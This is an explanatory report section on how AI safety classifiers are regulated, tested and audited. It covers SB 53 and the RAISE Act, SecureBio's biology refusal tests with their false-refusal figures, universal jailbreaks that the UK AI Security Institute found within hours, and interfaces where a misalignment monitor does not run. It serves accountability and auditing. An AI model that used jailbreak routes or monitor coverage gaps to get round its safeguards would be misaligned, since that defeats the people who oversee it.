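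California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model. They may redact details to protect public safety or trade secrets. They must report critical safety incidents to the state, but a classifier's miss counts as one only if it contributes to something like a death or a catastrophe. They don't have to report other misses, even of requests for weapons help. The law also forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which should make any published recall figure more trustworthy, but a company takes less legal risk if it doesn't publish one.

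New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, similarly requires published frameworks and incident reports. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster. Auditors who check whether a company followed its own framework will look at recall only if the company committed to a particular figure there, so companies that leave numbers out of their frameworks will pass more easily.

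The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. Six companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will choose auditors before those standards are settled. An auditor whom the company selects and pays also has a reason not to ask for the number that would most embarrass the company.

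None of these laws or agreements clearly compels a company to publish the recall of a chatbot's safety classifier. Article 15 could produce such figures for social media if regulators interpreted "error" to include misses. The AI Office or an auditor could privately ask a chatbot company for its classifier's recall.

### What outside testers have found

The most useful outside test of an AI company's safeguards measured both how often they let harmful requests through and how often they blocked benign ones. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, sent both kinds of biology request to two OpenAI models with their safeguards on, and OpenAI published the results.

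| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 66.2% | 82.9% |
| Benign requests allowed | 99.0% | 95.3% |

Out of 1,000 harmful and 1,000 benign requests, Astra would refuse 167 more of the harmful ones and 37 more of the benign ones. It became stricter in biology even though OpenAI had advertised it as better at avoiding needless refusals. In OpenAI's own test, the share of benign biology requests that the model answered fell from 98.9% to 97.8%, a smaller change in the same direction. Competition evidently didn't prevent OpenAI from accepting more false refusals in a dangerous subject.

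SecureBio decided which requests should be refused, and OpenAI's policy may allow some of the 17.1% that Astra answered. The test also counts refusals by the model itself, including vague answers, so it doesn't measure the recall of the classifier alone.

Testing the layers separately can reveal a weakness that doesn't show in the finished product. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a test of whether the model would help someone evade screening, with and without OpenAI's biological classifiers. Every version refused with production safeguards on, but an early version rarely refused with the classifiers off, although earlier models had. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request in the test. A tester with access only to the finished product would have seen perfect scores for both versions, and would not have known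 that the early one relied almost entirely on the classifiers to block these requests.

SecureBio had four days between getting access and delivering its first findings. It found the weakness in that time, but couldn't learn how the safeguards would hold up against months of attempts.

A safety classifier's recall is near zero against anyone who has a universal jailbreak, whatever its average recall on a test set. The UK's AI Security Institute found such a jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards with six hours of expert work. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but the institute couldn't check the final ones because of a configuration problem in the version OpenAI supplied. For GPT-5.6, the institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked to fix the reported attacks, and the institute expected to find similar ones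 with more testing.

OpenAI's own automated search of the same model gave a more reassuring result. The best universal jailbreak it found worked on 10% of a set of hacking tasks at first and on none after further fixes. Both results can be true because OpenAI was testing its fixes against one known attack, while the institute was looking for new ones.

Researchers can also audit a classifier without the company's cooperation if it is on sale. For *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent about five million queries from four datasets to five commercial moderation services. All five missed implicit hate speech, which uses coded language, especially when it targeted LGBTQIA+ people. They also wrongly flagged replies that argued against hate, reclaimed slurs, and posts about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people. OpenAI's and Amazon's services did slightly better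 than the others.

The services often relied on words for group identities, such as "black", to predict hate. Changing the threshold can't correct that, because a threshold that wrongly flags fewer posts also misses more coded hate. Hartmann and colleagues recommend that providers give customers better guidance on setting thresholds and be more open about their services' limits.

### Questions for an auditor

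If the company keeps a sign-off record, an auditor with access to the company's records would find many of the answers there. The right-hand column lists answers that should prompt further questions.

| Question | Weak answer |
|---|---|
| What are the recall and the false-positive rate at the threshold now in use? | "Comparable to our previous model", or an F1 score |
| Where did the test examples come from, and has anyone used them for tuning? | "A challenging internal set" |
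| How many independent examples are there, and how wide is the interval? | 97.6%, based on 21 transcripts |
| How does the result differ by language, subject and type of user? | One rate for all traffic |
| Which products, interfaces and accounts does the classifier not cover? | "All our main products" |
| Did the latest drop in blocks come from the threshold, the classifier or the definition of harm? | "60% fewer false positives" |
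| How long does a skilled attacker take to get a first answer, and then a reusable method? | Recall on single requests |
| Which safeguards act without telling the user? | "We can't discuss individual safeguards" |
| Did outsiders test the version that customers use? | A test of an earlier version, followed by fixes |

OpenAI described the coverage of its new misalignment monitor, which watches for agents exceeding their instructions, fairly well. OpenAI named one developer interface where the monitor doesn't run, and explained that on another it can't connect some requests into a single conversation or pause them. These statements are specific enough for an auditor to test by sending known bad examples through each interface.

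A company that explains its test gives the auditor a starting point, even if it reports only 81% recall. A company that reports 100% should have to show that its test contains attacks an earlier version of the classifier missed.
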